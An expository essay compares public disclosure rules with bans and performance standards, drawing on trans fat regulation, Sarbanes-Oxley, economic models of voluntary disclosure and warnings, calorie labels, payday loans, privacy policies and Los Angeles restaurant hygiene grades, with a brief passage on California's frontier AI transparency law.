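# Public disclosure of risky business practices as an alternative to banning them

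## What a disclosure rule requires and how it differs from a ban

A disclosure rule is a law that lets a risky business practice continue but makes the firm publish specified facts about it. Such rules require nutrition labels, fuel economy stickers on new cars and the published accounts of listed companies. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) traces the approach in the United States to two public scares. After journalists described filthy meatpacking plants, Congress required accurate labels on food in 1906. Millions of people lost their savings in the crash of 1929, and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made companies that sold stock to the public reveal their earnings and liabilities.

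By 2010, disclosure was a routine regulatory tool. In *Disclosure and Simplification as Regulatory Tools*, Sunstein (2010), then head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told federal agencies that Congress sometimes requires disclosure "instead of, or in addition to, mandates, subsidies, or bans". Relying on a label alone is riskier than adding one to a product that must also meet a safety limit, because without the limit the law leaves it to other people to get the firm to change.

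### One fat under four laws

Partially hydrogenated oils are the main source of artificial trans fat in processed food, and trans fat raises the risk of heart disease more than any other nutrient, calorie for calorie. A bakery that uses such an oil in its biscuits has different obligations under a disclosure rule than under a ban.

A ban forbids a practice, whatever the firm says about it. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2015 *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils (Removing Trans Fat)* barred manufacturers from adding these oils to most foods after June 18, 2018. A bakery that used them had to find another fat, even if its labels disclosed the risk and its customers understood it and still wanted the biscuits.

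A performance standard permits an activity only if it meets a set level of safety. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/649* (2019) allows at most 2 grams of trans fat per 100 grams of fat in food for consumers, excluding trans fat that occurs naturally in animal fat. It does not specify an oil or a method, so a bakery could keep a little of its old oil in a blend if the total stayed within the limit. This flexibility is the usual appeal of such standards. The Obama White House's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* advises agencies to specify the objective, where feasible, and let firms choose how to comply. A performance standard can still come close to a ban, and a limit of zero would effectively be one.

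Under a disclosure rule, the bakery can use as much of the oil as it likes, as long as it publishes the figure. The US took this approach from January 2006, when the FDA began requiring Nutrition Facts labels to list the amount of trans fat, until the ban took effect.

Confidential reporting requires a firm to give facts to a regulator but not to the public. The bakery would send its trans fat figures to the agency, and shoppers would see the same packet as before. The FDA's *Reportable Food Registry for Industry* shows how a regulator can use reports from firms. Food companies use it to report products that will probably cause serious harm to health, and the agency uses the reports to track patterns and decide where to inspect. Since the pressure on a firm comes from an inspector, it matters little whether shoppers could understand the report.

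These laws differ in what would put the bakery in breach. It breaks a ban by using the oil, and the European standard by exceeding 2 grams. It breaks a disclosure rule only by omitting the figure or giving a false one, and a confidential reporting rule only by failing to report or filing a false report.

The laws also differ in the signals they send firms. According to Fung and colleagues, a standard sends a clear signal and dictates the firm's response, while a tax sends a clear signal but lets the firm choose its response. A disclosure law does not specify whether, when or how the firm should change. The signal comes later, from the people who read the information, and the firm may misread it.

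Some other duties to inform resemble disclosure rules but work differently. Fung, Graham and Weil coined the term "targeted transparency" in *Full Disclosure*, a 2007 book on eighteen disclosure policies, to set apart rules that make organisations publish particular facts for a particular purpose. They do not count a warning such as "fasten your seat belt" as transparency, because it passes on an expert's conclusion without the facts behind it. Freedom of information laws open government files in general, to hold officials to account. The European trans fat regulation also requires a company that supplies ingredients to another food business to tell it the trans fat content if this exceeds the 2-gram level. This helps the performance standard work, but the regulation does not require anyone to pass the information on to shoppers.

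### Two hard cases

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in response to accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley* recounts that before Enron collapsed, its directors had waived parts of its code of ethics, which let the chief financial officer benefit from transactions involving the company. Section 406 of the act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires a public company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers, "and if not, the reason therefor". The company must also immediately disclose any change to the code or waiver of it. Congress could have been stricter by requiring every public company to adopt a code and forbidding waivers. When the US securities regulator, the SEC (2003), wrote the detailed rule, it added the chief executive to the officers covered.

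Rules of this form are called "comply or explain". This one is a disclosure rule by the breach test, because a company with no code obeys the law if it admits this and gives a reason, and the statute sets no standard for the reason. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) read the act the same way in *Disclosure*, a review of research on mandatory disclosure. The rule is still less neutral than a label, because Section 406 describes the code Congress had in mind, one that promotes honest conduct, accurate reports and obedience to the rules, and only companies without such a code have to explain themselves.

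A companion provision, section 407, requires companies to disclose whether the board committee that oversees their audits includes a financial expert. The SEC does not allow a company to meet this requirement by saying it has decided not to find out.

The other hard case comes from artificial intelligence. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws define these developers by the computing power used in training, and California sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A system card is a developer's report, released with a model, on how it tested the model and what it found. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, including research on the next model.

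The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and to comply with it. A committee analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as a light-touch measure that relies on transparency. That description fits the duty to publish better than the duty to comply, because a developer that published a framework, ignored it and openly admitted doing so would still face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore combines a disclosure rule with a conduct rule, but the conduct rule is unusual because the firm writes it. The law lists ten topics that the framework must address and does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so a developer can commit to little and have few commitments it could violate. The law also provides for some confidential reporting. Summaries of the risks from internal deployment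 go to a state emergency office and are exempt from California's public records law.

### The action cycle

A ban works through the firm's fear of a penalty. A disclosure rule works less directly, through what Weil, Graham and Fung call the action cycle in their *Science* article *Targeting Transparency* (2013): people receive information and act on it, and firms respond to their actions. People have to see the information, understand it and change a choice because of it. The firm then has to notice the change and reduce the risk in response, but it might instead ignore the change or respond in some other way.

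The 2004 paper by Fung and colleagues splits the cycle into six parts, and their example of restaurant grades in Los Angeles County shows each of them:

1. The county adopts a disclosure rule. Since 1997 restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade in the window.
2. New information appears. The grade is an A, B or C, which reflects an inspector's 100-point checklist with deductions for things like rodent droppings and unwashed hands.
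3. A diner sees a C and weighs it against the menu and the price.
4. The diner eats somewhere else.
5. The manager notices that business is down and works out why.
6. The manager cleans up the kitchen.

Early research on the scheme found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. The last finding matters most for policy. Fung and colleagues say a rule has effects if it changes how people and firms behave, and is effective if those changes serve the rule's purpose. If shoppers read nutrition labels and switch to biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have had an effect but have done little to reduce heart disease.

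Restaurant grades are close to an ideal case for disclosure. The information is simple, diners see it on the door when they are choosing where to eat, and there is usually another restaurant nearby. Medical errors suit disclosure much less well. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it recommended that hospitals disclose serious ones publicly. Fung and colleagues judged that the state disclosure systems had proved ineffective by 2004. Telling an error from an unlucky outcome can take a long investigation. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and relied on advice from their doctors, families and friends, and many had little choice of hospital. Enforcement was also weak, because few people are present when an error happens and even the doctor may not know about it.

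Disclosures can inform intermediaries as well as customers. Intermediaries are the journalists, raters, auditors, researchers and campaign groups that interpret disclosures for others. Environmental groups, for example, have used raw data on toxic pollution to rank factories, and residents can search the rankings by zip code. US employers must give workers information about hazardous chemicals, and Loewenstein and colleagues cite a finding that this has more impact where a union can interpret the rather complex material and act on it. However, an intermediary's aims may differ from those of the people it claims to speak for, since a local group, for example, can gain members by exaggerating a threat.

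Firms also sometimes act before anyone has reacted. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out. Fung and colleagues take this as a sign that managers were predicting the public's response. If so, the cycle still explains the change, but the firms were responding to a reaction they expected rather than one that had happened.

Weil and colleagues would use a tool other than disclosure where experts have no agreed way to measure the risk, where nobody can explain it clearly, or where the agency in charge lacks the capacity to run the system. If the government wants firms to adopt a specific safety practice, a standard may work better. They would consider a ban where disclosure would produce "variable responses that perpetuate unacceptable hazards to the public". Their example is mercury in food. If the food carried a mercury label,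 some shoppers would avoid it, while others would miss the label, misread it or buy the food because it was cheap. Some producers would reduce the contamination, and others would keep selling to the remaining buyers. A government might accept these varied responses to sugar or calories in order to preserve free choice, but probably not to a poison.

They did not have much evidence for this judgement about types of hazard. They acknowledge that little was known at the time about how disclosure compares with taxes and product bans, even for obesity, where governments had tried all three.

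### Five premises

There are reasons to like disclosure that have nothing to do with replacing a ban. Sunstein counts informed choice as a value in itself, and someone who agrees can support a label that changes no firm's behaviour. The claim that a government can leave a risky practice legal *because* firms must publish it is much stronger. It needs something like the following to be true:

1. The practice can be described accurately, and someone can check the description. Loewenstein and colleagues contrast a restaurant's calorie counts, which a laboratory can test, with a doctor's statement that a patient is ideal for a clinical trial. Nobody can verify whether the doctor believes it or wants the referral fee.
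2. Someone outside the firm can understand the description. This can be the buyer or an intermediary. It is easy to overestimate buyers here: Fung and colleagues wrote that most US shoppers did not comprehend what "calorie" or "carbohydrate" meant.
3. Those who understand it can impose a cost on the firm, by buying elsewhere, selling its shares, leaving their jobs or campaigning. Hazard labels in workplaces have had little impact partly because many workers can neither move to a safer job nor change conditions in the one they have.
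4. That cost exceeds what the practice earns. Suppose the old oil saves the bakery $1 million a year and the label loses it $400,000 in sales. The bakery will keep the oil and print an honest label.
5. The harm done by firms that do not change is tolerable. Mercury fails here even if most producers respond well. Third-party harm, meaning harm to people who neither sold nor bought the product, makes this premise harder to meet, because the victims never had a choice that a label could inform.

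The fourth premise is that the firm stops the practice if *L* > *g*, where *g* is the extra profit from the practice and *L* is the loss the firm expects from publishing it. Under a ban, a firm that cares only about money compares *g* with the fine multiplied by the chance that an inspector catches it. A legislature can raise a fine that is too low or pay for more inspectors, but it has no such control over *L*, which depends on how much customers care and what else they can buy. *L* also depends on whether the firm judges their reaction correctly. A cereal maker whose sugary brands are losing sales may wrongly blame a rival's advertising and so underestimate *L*.

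Both tools depend on the first premise, because an inspector cannot enforce a ban on a practice that nobody can identify. The second and third premises are harder for disclosure to meet. A ban needs officials who understand the practice and have the power to punish it, whereas a disclosure rule relies on people with understanding and leverage coming forward without being appointed. For some practices, there may be nobody outside the firm who knows enough to judge what it has published.

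## Economic arguments for publishing a risk instead of forbidding it

The economic case for disclosure starts from three claims: buyers differ in the risks they will accept, firms know more about their products than regulators do, and a ban removes a product's good uses along with its bad ones.

### What a ban costs willing buyers

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, say that someone should buy a risky product if and only if it is worth at least as much to them as the cost of making it plus the harm it will do them.

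Suppose ten people value a product at $10, $20 and so on up to $100. It costs $20 to make, sells at that price and does each user $50 worth of harm. Once the harm is counted, only the three people who value the product at more than $70 gain from buying it, and together they gain $60. If nobody knows about the harm, the eight people who value it at more than $20 buy it, and the group loses $40 overall. A ban brings the total to zero. A label that everybody understands brings it to $60, because the people who gain from the product can keep buying it.

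Loewenstein and colleagues call regulatory mandates "blunt swords". An energy-efficiency requirement can leave people with appliances that work less well, whereas calorie counts on a menu help people who want to lose weight without affecting everyone else.

If people who miss the label in the example buy as before, the label beats the ban as long as more than 40% of buyers understand it. This threshold rises steeply with the size of the harm. At $70 of harm per user instead of $50, it is 95%, because each mistaken purchase does more harm and fewer people have a good reason to buy. These figures leave out any harm to third parties. Differences among buyers therefore support disclosure only if enough of them understand the label.

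Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025), in *Consumer Misperceptions and Product Differentiation*, reach a similar conclusion about product variety. Variety generally helps informed, rational buyers, but it can make buyers worse off who misjudge the products, especially those who overestimate the benefits.

Buyers can also learn from their mistakes. Hurwitz and Dickinson argue in *The Consumer Protection Paradox* that some harms work as "tuition", a limited loss that teaches people to choose better next time. Someone who buys uncomfortable shoes, for example, learns from it. But people learn nothing from harms that appear late or have a hidden cause. Someone who eats trans fat for years and then has a heart attack can't trace it to a brand of biscuit.

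To ban the right products, a regulator needs to know how harmful they are and how much they are worth to their users, whereas to write a disclosure rule it only needs to know which fact to ask firms for. This is an advantage of disclosure, provided that firms have the fact.

### Why a firm might publish without being told to

If buyers care about a risk, a safe firm has a reason to advertise its safety. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under some conditions even quite dangerous firms would publish their risks. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can withhold facts but can't misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose the lie or because the law forbids lying.

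Suppose five firms each sell one unit of a product, with hazard levels from 1 to 5. Buyers know there is one firm at each level but not which is which. They pay $100 minus $10 times the hazard they expect.

If no firm publishes its hazard level, buyers expect a hazard of 3 and pay every firm $70. The safest firm can get $90 by publishing, so it does. The other four now have an average hazard of 3.5, and buyers will pay them only $65. The firm at level 2 publishes and gets $80. Buyers then pay the remaining silent firms $60, so the firm at level 3 publishes and gets $70. The last two would now get $55 each by staying silent, so the firm at level 4 publishes and gets $60. The firm at level 5 gets $50 whether it publishes or not, since buyers know its level by elimination.

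When buyers assume that a seller who withholds information has very bad news, sellers have a reason to disclose voluntarily. Economists call this process unravelling, and Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism". If this always happened, disclosure rules would be unnecessary.

It stops working once publishing has a cost. Suppose each firm must pay $12 to have its hazard level certified and published.

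| Hazard level | Price if the firm publishes | Price minus the $12 cost | Price if it stays silent along with every more hazardous firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $78 | $70 |
| 2 | $80 | $68 | $65 |
| 3 | $70 | $58 | $60 |
| 4 | $60 | $48 | $55 |
| 5 | $50 | $38 | $50 |

The two safest firms still publish. The firm at level 3 stays silent because it would keep $58 if it published and gets $60 if it doesn't. The two worst firms have even less reason to publish. The three most hazardous products all sell for $60, and buyers can't tell them apart.

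Evidence suggests that unravelling is incomplete in real markets. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2018) reported signs of "countersignaling", where a good seller stays silent because it has little left to prove. In that case silence isn't always bad news, and buyers would be wrong to treat it with extreme scepticism. Loewenstein and colleagues think free markets would fail to provide much, and perhaps most, of the information in mandatory disclosures. Buyers could pay someone to investigate products, but other people can copy an informed buyer's choices for free, so too few people pay.

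### What a mandate adds

A disclosure rule would force the three silent firms to publish, and their products would then sell for $70, $60 and $50. On these numbers alone the rule is a waste, because it costs the firms $36 and otherwise only transfers money between buyers and firms, since buyers had been overpaying the worst firm by $10 and underpaying the firm at level 3 by the same amount.

Disclosure is worth its cost only if the information changes somebody's decision. A cautious buyer might avoid the worst product once its risk is published. The worst firm also gains a reason to improve, because cutting its hazard from 5 to 4 raises its price by $10 under the rule, whereas if the firm were silent, nobody would notice the improvement and the price would stay at $60.

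The case for a mandate is stronger when buyers don't know that the hazard exists, because then a firm's silence doesn't make them suspicious. In the example, they would pay the full $100 for any product whose maker said nothing. Even the safest firm would lose $10 by announcing that its hazard level was only 1, so no firm would publish.

*Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may contain a potentially harmful ingredient, such as asbestos or nicotine. Some customers know that the ingredient may be harmful but not how much of it the product contains, while others have never heard of the problem. The more unaware customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose the amount, because doing so would also alert them to the problem. Better-targeted advertising therefore leads to more voluntary disclosure, since the firm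 can reassure worried customers without alarming the others.

Li and colleagues compare a weak mandate, which makes the firm reveal that the product contains something potentially harmful, with a full mandate, which makes it publish the amount. The full mandate gives the firm the strongest incentive to reduce the harm. But it can also make the product so unprofitable that the firm never launches it, which may leave buyers worse off than under the weak mandate.

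### Why regulators ban when they could label

Regulators, like firms, often know things that buyers don't, and the economist Robin Hanson has asked why regulators don't simply tell them. In *The "Would Have Banned" Label* (1996), he proposed a law, perhaps a constitutional amendment, to stop regulators from banning any product that does no substantial harm to third parties. They could instead label it with a skull and crossbones, a dead cat or a big "BAD" to show that they would have banned it if they could. Rational buyers would learn as much from the label as from a ban, and anyone with a good reason to buy the product still could.

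Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, considers the usual defenses of bans. If checking every packet for a warning mark is too much trouble, a government could confine marked products to special shops and even make customers pass a test before they enter. If people are too irrational to heed the mark, it is odd that they vote for politicians who ban things. Drug regulation also doesn't seem to treat contagious diseases differently from other illnesses, as one would expect if bans were there to protect third parties.

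*Warning Labels as Cheap-Talk* (2003) argues that buyers have reason not to believe a regulator's warning label. Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send and that the listener can't check. A regulator whose aims differ even slightly from the buyer's has a motive to distort the truth slightly, and the buyer knows this.

Suppose a drink's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and fully informed buyers would buy that many units. The regulator, worried about road accidents, always wants them to buy 10 fewer. If buyers believed exact scores, the regulator would score a drink of quality 70 at 60. Buyers would learn to add the 10 back, the regulator would lower its scores further, and exact scores would stop being informative.

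Only two labels remain believable, "bad" for drinks of quality below 70 and "good" for those above it. For a drink of exactly 70, the regulator wants sales of 60. Buyers who see "bad" assume an average quality of 35 and buy 35, while buyers who see "good" buy 85. Both miss the regulator's target by 25, so the regulator gains nothing by mislabelling. But a drink of quality 5 now gets the same label as one of quality 65.

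If the regulator can also ban drinks, it will ban the one of quality 5, because otherwise buyers will buy 35 units of it. Once buyers expect this, they take the absence of a ban as a good sign and buy more of the drinks still on sale. Poor drinks that are still legal then sell too well, so the regulator bans those too. In the simplest outcome, it bans everything below about 47, and buyers buy about 73 units of any drink still on sale. If buyers could judge quality for themselves, the same regulator would ban only the drinks below 20.

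In *A Model of Paternalism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that regulators ban products "because extreme advice will not be believed". Taking away the power to ban would make their warnings more credible. In his thesis, he finds that buyers are better off without bans when every level of quality is equally likely, although bans can be better when quality is distributed differently.

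His general theorem covers only cases where the regulator wants people to use *more* of something than they would choose to, such as an official who thinks people take too few medicines. In those cases, it shows that both sides gain from giving up bans. A regulator who worries about a risky practice usually wants less of it, and the theorem gives no reason to give up the ban in that case.

The evidence on whether people discount official warnings is mixed. *Market Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events* (Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee, 2018) found that changes to a drug's safety label cut demand by 16.9% within two years, or by 4.7% after accounting for patients who switched to other drugs. So people respond to warnings from a regulator that also has the power to ban. But doctors choose most of these drugs, and they are better placed than a shopper to judge a warning. The result also doesn't show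 whether demand fell enough, and it is compatible with Hanson's model, which predicts that people will partly disbelieve warnings.

Hanson doubts that his model explains which things governments ban. In a second post, *Explaining Paternalism*, he points out that about 1% of people who climb Everest die, and that such sports face little regulation. He now thinks people support paternalism mostly because of social status.

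His argument matters less for most disclosure rules than it does for warnings. Buyers have to trust the regulator's judgment behind a "would have banned" label, but a laboratory can check a trans fat figure whatever the regulator's motives. Disclosure therefore avoids the cheap-talk problem only where outsiders can verify what the firm publishes.

### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

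The unravelling argument assumes that firms know their own hazard levels, but finding out can be expensive. Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that the top twenty drug makers spent about $800 million in 2003 just on monitoring the safety of drugs already approved. They ask what happens if a firm can choose not to learn how hazardous its products are.

Mandatory publication can leave buyers knowing less than voluntary publication would, because it can remove a firm's incentive to test. Suppose a firm has no idea which of the five hazard levels applies to its product, and buyers who think it hasn't tested will pay $70. If publication is voluntary, a result of 1 or 2 raises the price by $20 or $10, and the firm can withhold a 4 or a 5. The test is therefore worth $6 to the firm on average, and the firm will run it if it costs less than that. If publication is mandatory, a 4 or a 5 lowers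 the price by as much as a 1 or a 2 raises it. The test is then worth nothing on average, so the firm doesn't run it.

In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, testing still has some value to a firm when disclosure is mandatory, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. But the value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Either rule can be better overall, because a mandate stops firms from hiding bad results but also leaves fewer results to publish.

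Mandatory disclosure also makes it safe for a firm not to test for risks. When publication is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent firm of hiding something. If publication is mandatory and firms obey, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they treat it as average.

Requiring firms to test for risks as well as publish them would remove the incentive to stay ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell leave this requirement out of their model because they say it isn't feasible if the government can't see what testing would cost each firm. The government might then demand tests that cost more than the information is worth. This objection is fair when the harm is small, but when the harm is large, even an expensive test is likely to be worth it. The SEC adopted a modest rule of this kind when it refused to let companies say they had decided not to find out whether they had a financial expert.

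But a duty to test weakens one of the original arguments for disclosure, that the regulator doesn't need to understand the hazard well. The regulator has to specify the test, or firms will pick one that is unlikely to find anything, and specifying a useful test requires a fairly good understanding of the hazard.

Polinsky and Shavell's result also depends on who pays for the harm. Under strict liability, a firm must compensate its customers for any harm, however careful it was. Buyers then don't need to worry about the risk, so firms have no reason to hide it and requiring publication makes no difference. Firms still have a reason to test, because they need to know what compensation will cost them. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. A careful firm's customers bear the harm themselves, so buyers need to know the risk, firms have a reason to hide it, and requiring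 publication matters again.

### How a ban can reassure buyers

A ban takes options away, but Wickelgren shows in *The effect of consumer inferences on privacy regulation when information is costly* that it can also increase sales of the products that remain.

For example, suppose none of the five firms publishes its hazard level and the government bans the product at level 5. The average hazard buyers expect falls from 3 to 2.5. A buyer who is twice as cautious as the others, and is willing to pay $100 minus $20 times the expected hazard, would pay up to $40 before the ban and $50 after it. If the price is $45, this person buys the product only after the ban.

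Wickelgren's model has one firm, whose product may do high, medium or low harm to its customers' privacy. Customers differ in how vulnerable they are, and each can spend time and effort to find out how harmful the product is. A ban on the high-harm version hurts the least vulnerable people, who would have gained from using it. It also raises the welfare from the medium- and low-harm versions, because more people are willing to buy them.

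This second effect can be large enough to justify banning a product that does more good than harm. If research is so costly that nobody does it, the high-harm product produces a net benefit as long as its harm is less than four times the average, but a ban becomes worthwhile at some level of harm below twice the average. In the abstract of a later version, Wickelgren says the purpose of such a ban is "not so much to protect consumers" from the harmful product as to encourage them to buy the safer ones.

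The result depends on the assumption that no easily read label could do the same job, which a supporter of disclosure would dispute. Wickelgren argues that people can't learn from a warning such as "this product may expose sensitive data" how likely or serious the exposure is, or what it would mean for them in particular. They might learn this from a fuller document, but reading it would take real effort. Wickelgren accepts that informing people without limiting their options would always be better if they were fully rational and becoming informed took no effort. In the model, too, a ban is never the right choice when becoming informed takes very little effort. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard a given risk is to understand, which will differ between a calorie count and a privacy policy.

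Hanson and Wickelgren both assume that buyers treat permission as a good sign about a product. Wickelgren sees this as a benefit of bans, while Hanson thinks it pushes regulators to ban too much. In *Robin, Radon, and Regulation*, the economist Bryan Caplan gives an example of this inference misleading a buyer. While having a house built, Caplan was offered a vent for radon, a dangerous indoor pollutant. Caplan declined, reasoning that the risk must be very small if even the US Environmental Protection Agency left the choice to homeowners, but regretted it after reading more about radon. The lack of a requirement was much weaker evidence about the risk than it had seemed.

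## When buyers can judge a risk

How much a disclosure rule can add depends partly on what buyers can work out without one. Someone trying on a coat can tell that it is too tight. But radon has no colour or smell, so Caplan could have lived in the new house for decades without finding out whether refusing the vent was a mistake.

### Qualities that buyers can see, learn or never judge

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which buyers can check before they pay, from experience qualities, which they discover by using the product. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after using the product. In one of their examples, a patient recovers from surgery to remove an appendix but can't tell whether the appendix was diseased.

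Most products have qualities of all three kinds.

| Product | Search quality | Experience quality | Credence quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet of biscuits | Price | Taste | What the fat does to the heart over 20 years |
| Car repair | Quoted price | Whether the car now starts | Whether the old part needed replacing |
| Restaurant meal | Menu | Flavour and service | How the kitchen stored the chicken |
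| Social network | Layout | Whether it is fun to use | Who receives the user's data |

A disclosure rule adds little for search qualities, which buyers can judge before they buy. It can help a lot with experience qualities, which buyers can judge only after they buy, if the first mistake is expensive, as it is with a loan the borrower can't repay. Buyers can't judge credence qualities even after they buy, so they need somebody else's measurement. Much of what people would want to know about an AI product is of this kind. A hygiene grade on a restaurant door in effect turns a credence quality into a search quality, but diners can't check the grade, so it is only as good as the inspection behind it.

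The classes overlap in practice. Writing in the magazine Choices, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie point out that diners can see some aspects of hygiene, such as a dirty bathroom, and form beliefs about others over time. A brand name can sometimes give buyers a rough idea of a quality they can't see. Before Los Angeles introduced hygiene grade cards, chain restaurants there were cleaner on average than independent ones, which Jin and Leslie attribute to the chains' reputations.

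### Five conditions for an informed choice

Information protects a buyer only if:

1. The buyer bears the risk. Someone who reads that a car pollutes may understand the figure perfectly and buy the car anyway, because other people breathe the fumes.
2. The buyer sees the information when choosing.
3. The buyer understands what it means for them.
4. The buyer can use it to compare sellers.
5. The buyer has an alternative they can afford.

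Buyers need information that lets them compare brands if they are to choose a safer one. In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success*, Craswell (2013) contrasts two kinds of information about cigarettes. Every American packet carried the same warning from the Surgeon General, and no company ever advertised it. Tar and nicotine figures varied between brands, and the makers of low-tar cigarettes paid to advertise them. A uniform warning can teach people that a type of product is dangerous, but it doesn't help them choose between brands. Comparative figures can create a different problem, because shoppers who see a lot of publicity about low-salt food may decide that they can eat as much of it as they like.

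Calorie counts on menus seem to meet all five conditions. The diner bears the risk, the number is next to the price, and the menu offers lighter dishes. New York City made chain restaurants post calories in 2008. In *Calorie Labeling and Food Choices* (2009), Brian Elbel and colleagues collected receipts and survey answers from 1,156 adults at fast-food restaurants in poor neighbourhoods of New York and in Newark, which had no calorie-posting rule. About 28% of the New Yorkers who saw the counts said the information had influenced their choice, but the receipts showed no detectable change in the calories people bought.

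*Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (2011), by Bryan Bollinger, Leslie and Alan Sorensen, had far more data because it used Starbucks' own transaction records, and it compared New York with Boston and Philadelphia. Average calories per transaction fell by 6%, or about 15 calories, almost entirely because people changed the food they bought with their drinks. The two results are compatible, since fast-food orders differ by hundreds of calories and a 6% change could easily go undetected in a sample of about a thousand receipts. Starbucks' customers may also care more about calories. Either way, the effect on buyers was small even under good conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues predict that calorie labels will change what restaurants sell more than what diners choose.

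Payday loans are harder for buyers to understand. A typical lender charges $15 for each $100 borrowed until the next payday, so a $300 loan costs $45 for two weeks. Many borrowers can't repay it then and pay another $45 to renew. After three months of renewals, they have paid $270 in fees and still owe the $300. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires American lenders to state an annual percentage rate, which is about 390% for this loan. But Craswell mentions research in which 90% of consumers didn't understand how such a rate relates to simple interest.

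Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse tested other ways of presenting the cost in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011). In a field experiment at a national chain of payday lenders, some borrowers received information about the cost of their loan with their cash, and others didn't. One version compared the annual rate with the rates on other kinds of loan. Another added up the fees in dollars over successive renewals and compared them with the cost of the same debt on a credit card. A third showed how many times typical borrowers renew. Information that made people add up the fees over time reduced how often they borrowed by about 10% over the next four months.

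That is a worthwhile effect for a few lines of print, but about nine-tenths of the borrowing continued. Some of these borrowers may have understood the cost and decided the loan was worth it. Others probably had no credit card or savings to use instead, and a clearer table of fees doesn't give them another source of money.

Privacy policies rarely help buyers judge a risk, because hardly anyone reads them. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every site they visited. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up to a social network that didn't exist. About 74% skipped its privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. The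 terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this.

People may care about privacy, though. Janice Tsai and colleagues built a shopping search engine that showed a simple privacy rating next to each retailer. They reported in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011) that shoppers tended to choose the more protective sites, and some paid extra to do so. The rating met the second, third and fourth conditions. Such a rating wouldn't help much with a social network that all of a person's friends already use.

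### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grades are the usual example of a disclosure rule that works. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously to put inspection grades in restaurant windows, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could see the results.

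Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, used this sudden change to measure what the information did. They had every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, tax records showing the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions for the whole of California. They reported three results:

- The grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%.
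- Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had no connection with its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

Inspectors might have given higher scores only because a bad grade could now drive away a restaurant's customers. The hospital figures were therefore important to the argument, since a fall in illness presumably meant that kitchens had become cleaner. Jin and Leslie also found that the fall in illness was too large to come entirely from diners moving to restaurants that were already clean.

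Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule, and until then restaurants there received a card but could choose whether to display it. The effects in these cities were almost as large as where display was mandatory. This could fit the unravelling argument, in which firms publish voluntarily because buyers distrust those that don't. But the restaurants may instead have expected the city to require display soon.

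Nearly 30 other jurisdictions, including New York, South Korea and the United Kingdom, later adopted restaurant grades. Officials and commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

### Grades that measured very little

In *Fudging the nudge* (2012), the law professor Daniel Ho had already examined restaurant grading elsewhere, in San Diego, New York and several other cities, and found essentially no benefit. In San Diego, as Craswell recounts, the cut-offs were so low that 99% of restaurants had an A. Diners there could see and understand the grade but couldn't use it to choose between restaurants.

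New York's grades varied more, but partly because inspectors scored differently. The forms were complicated and left inspectors a lot of discretion, and the scoring didn't concentrate on the problems that health experts consider most serious. Kitchens can also change within days, so a fair grade could soon be out of date. A restaurant with a low grade could ask for another inspection and had to display only the later result. Inspectors therefore spent a lot of time revisiting B restaurants that wanted an A, and relatively little on C restaurants, which were presumably the dirtiest.

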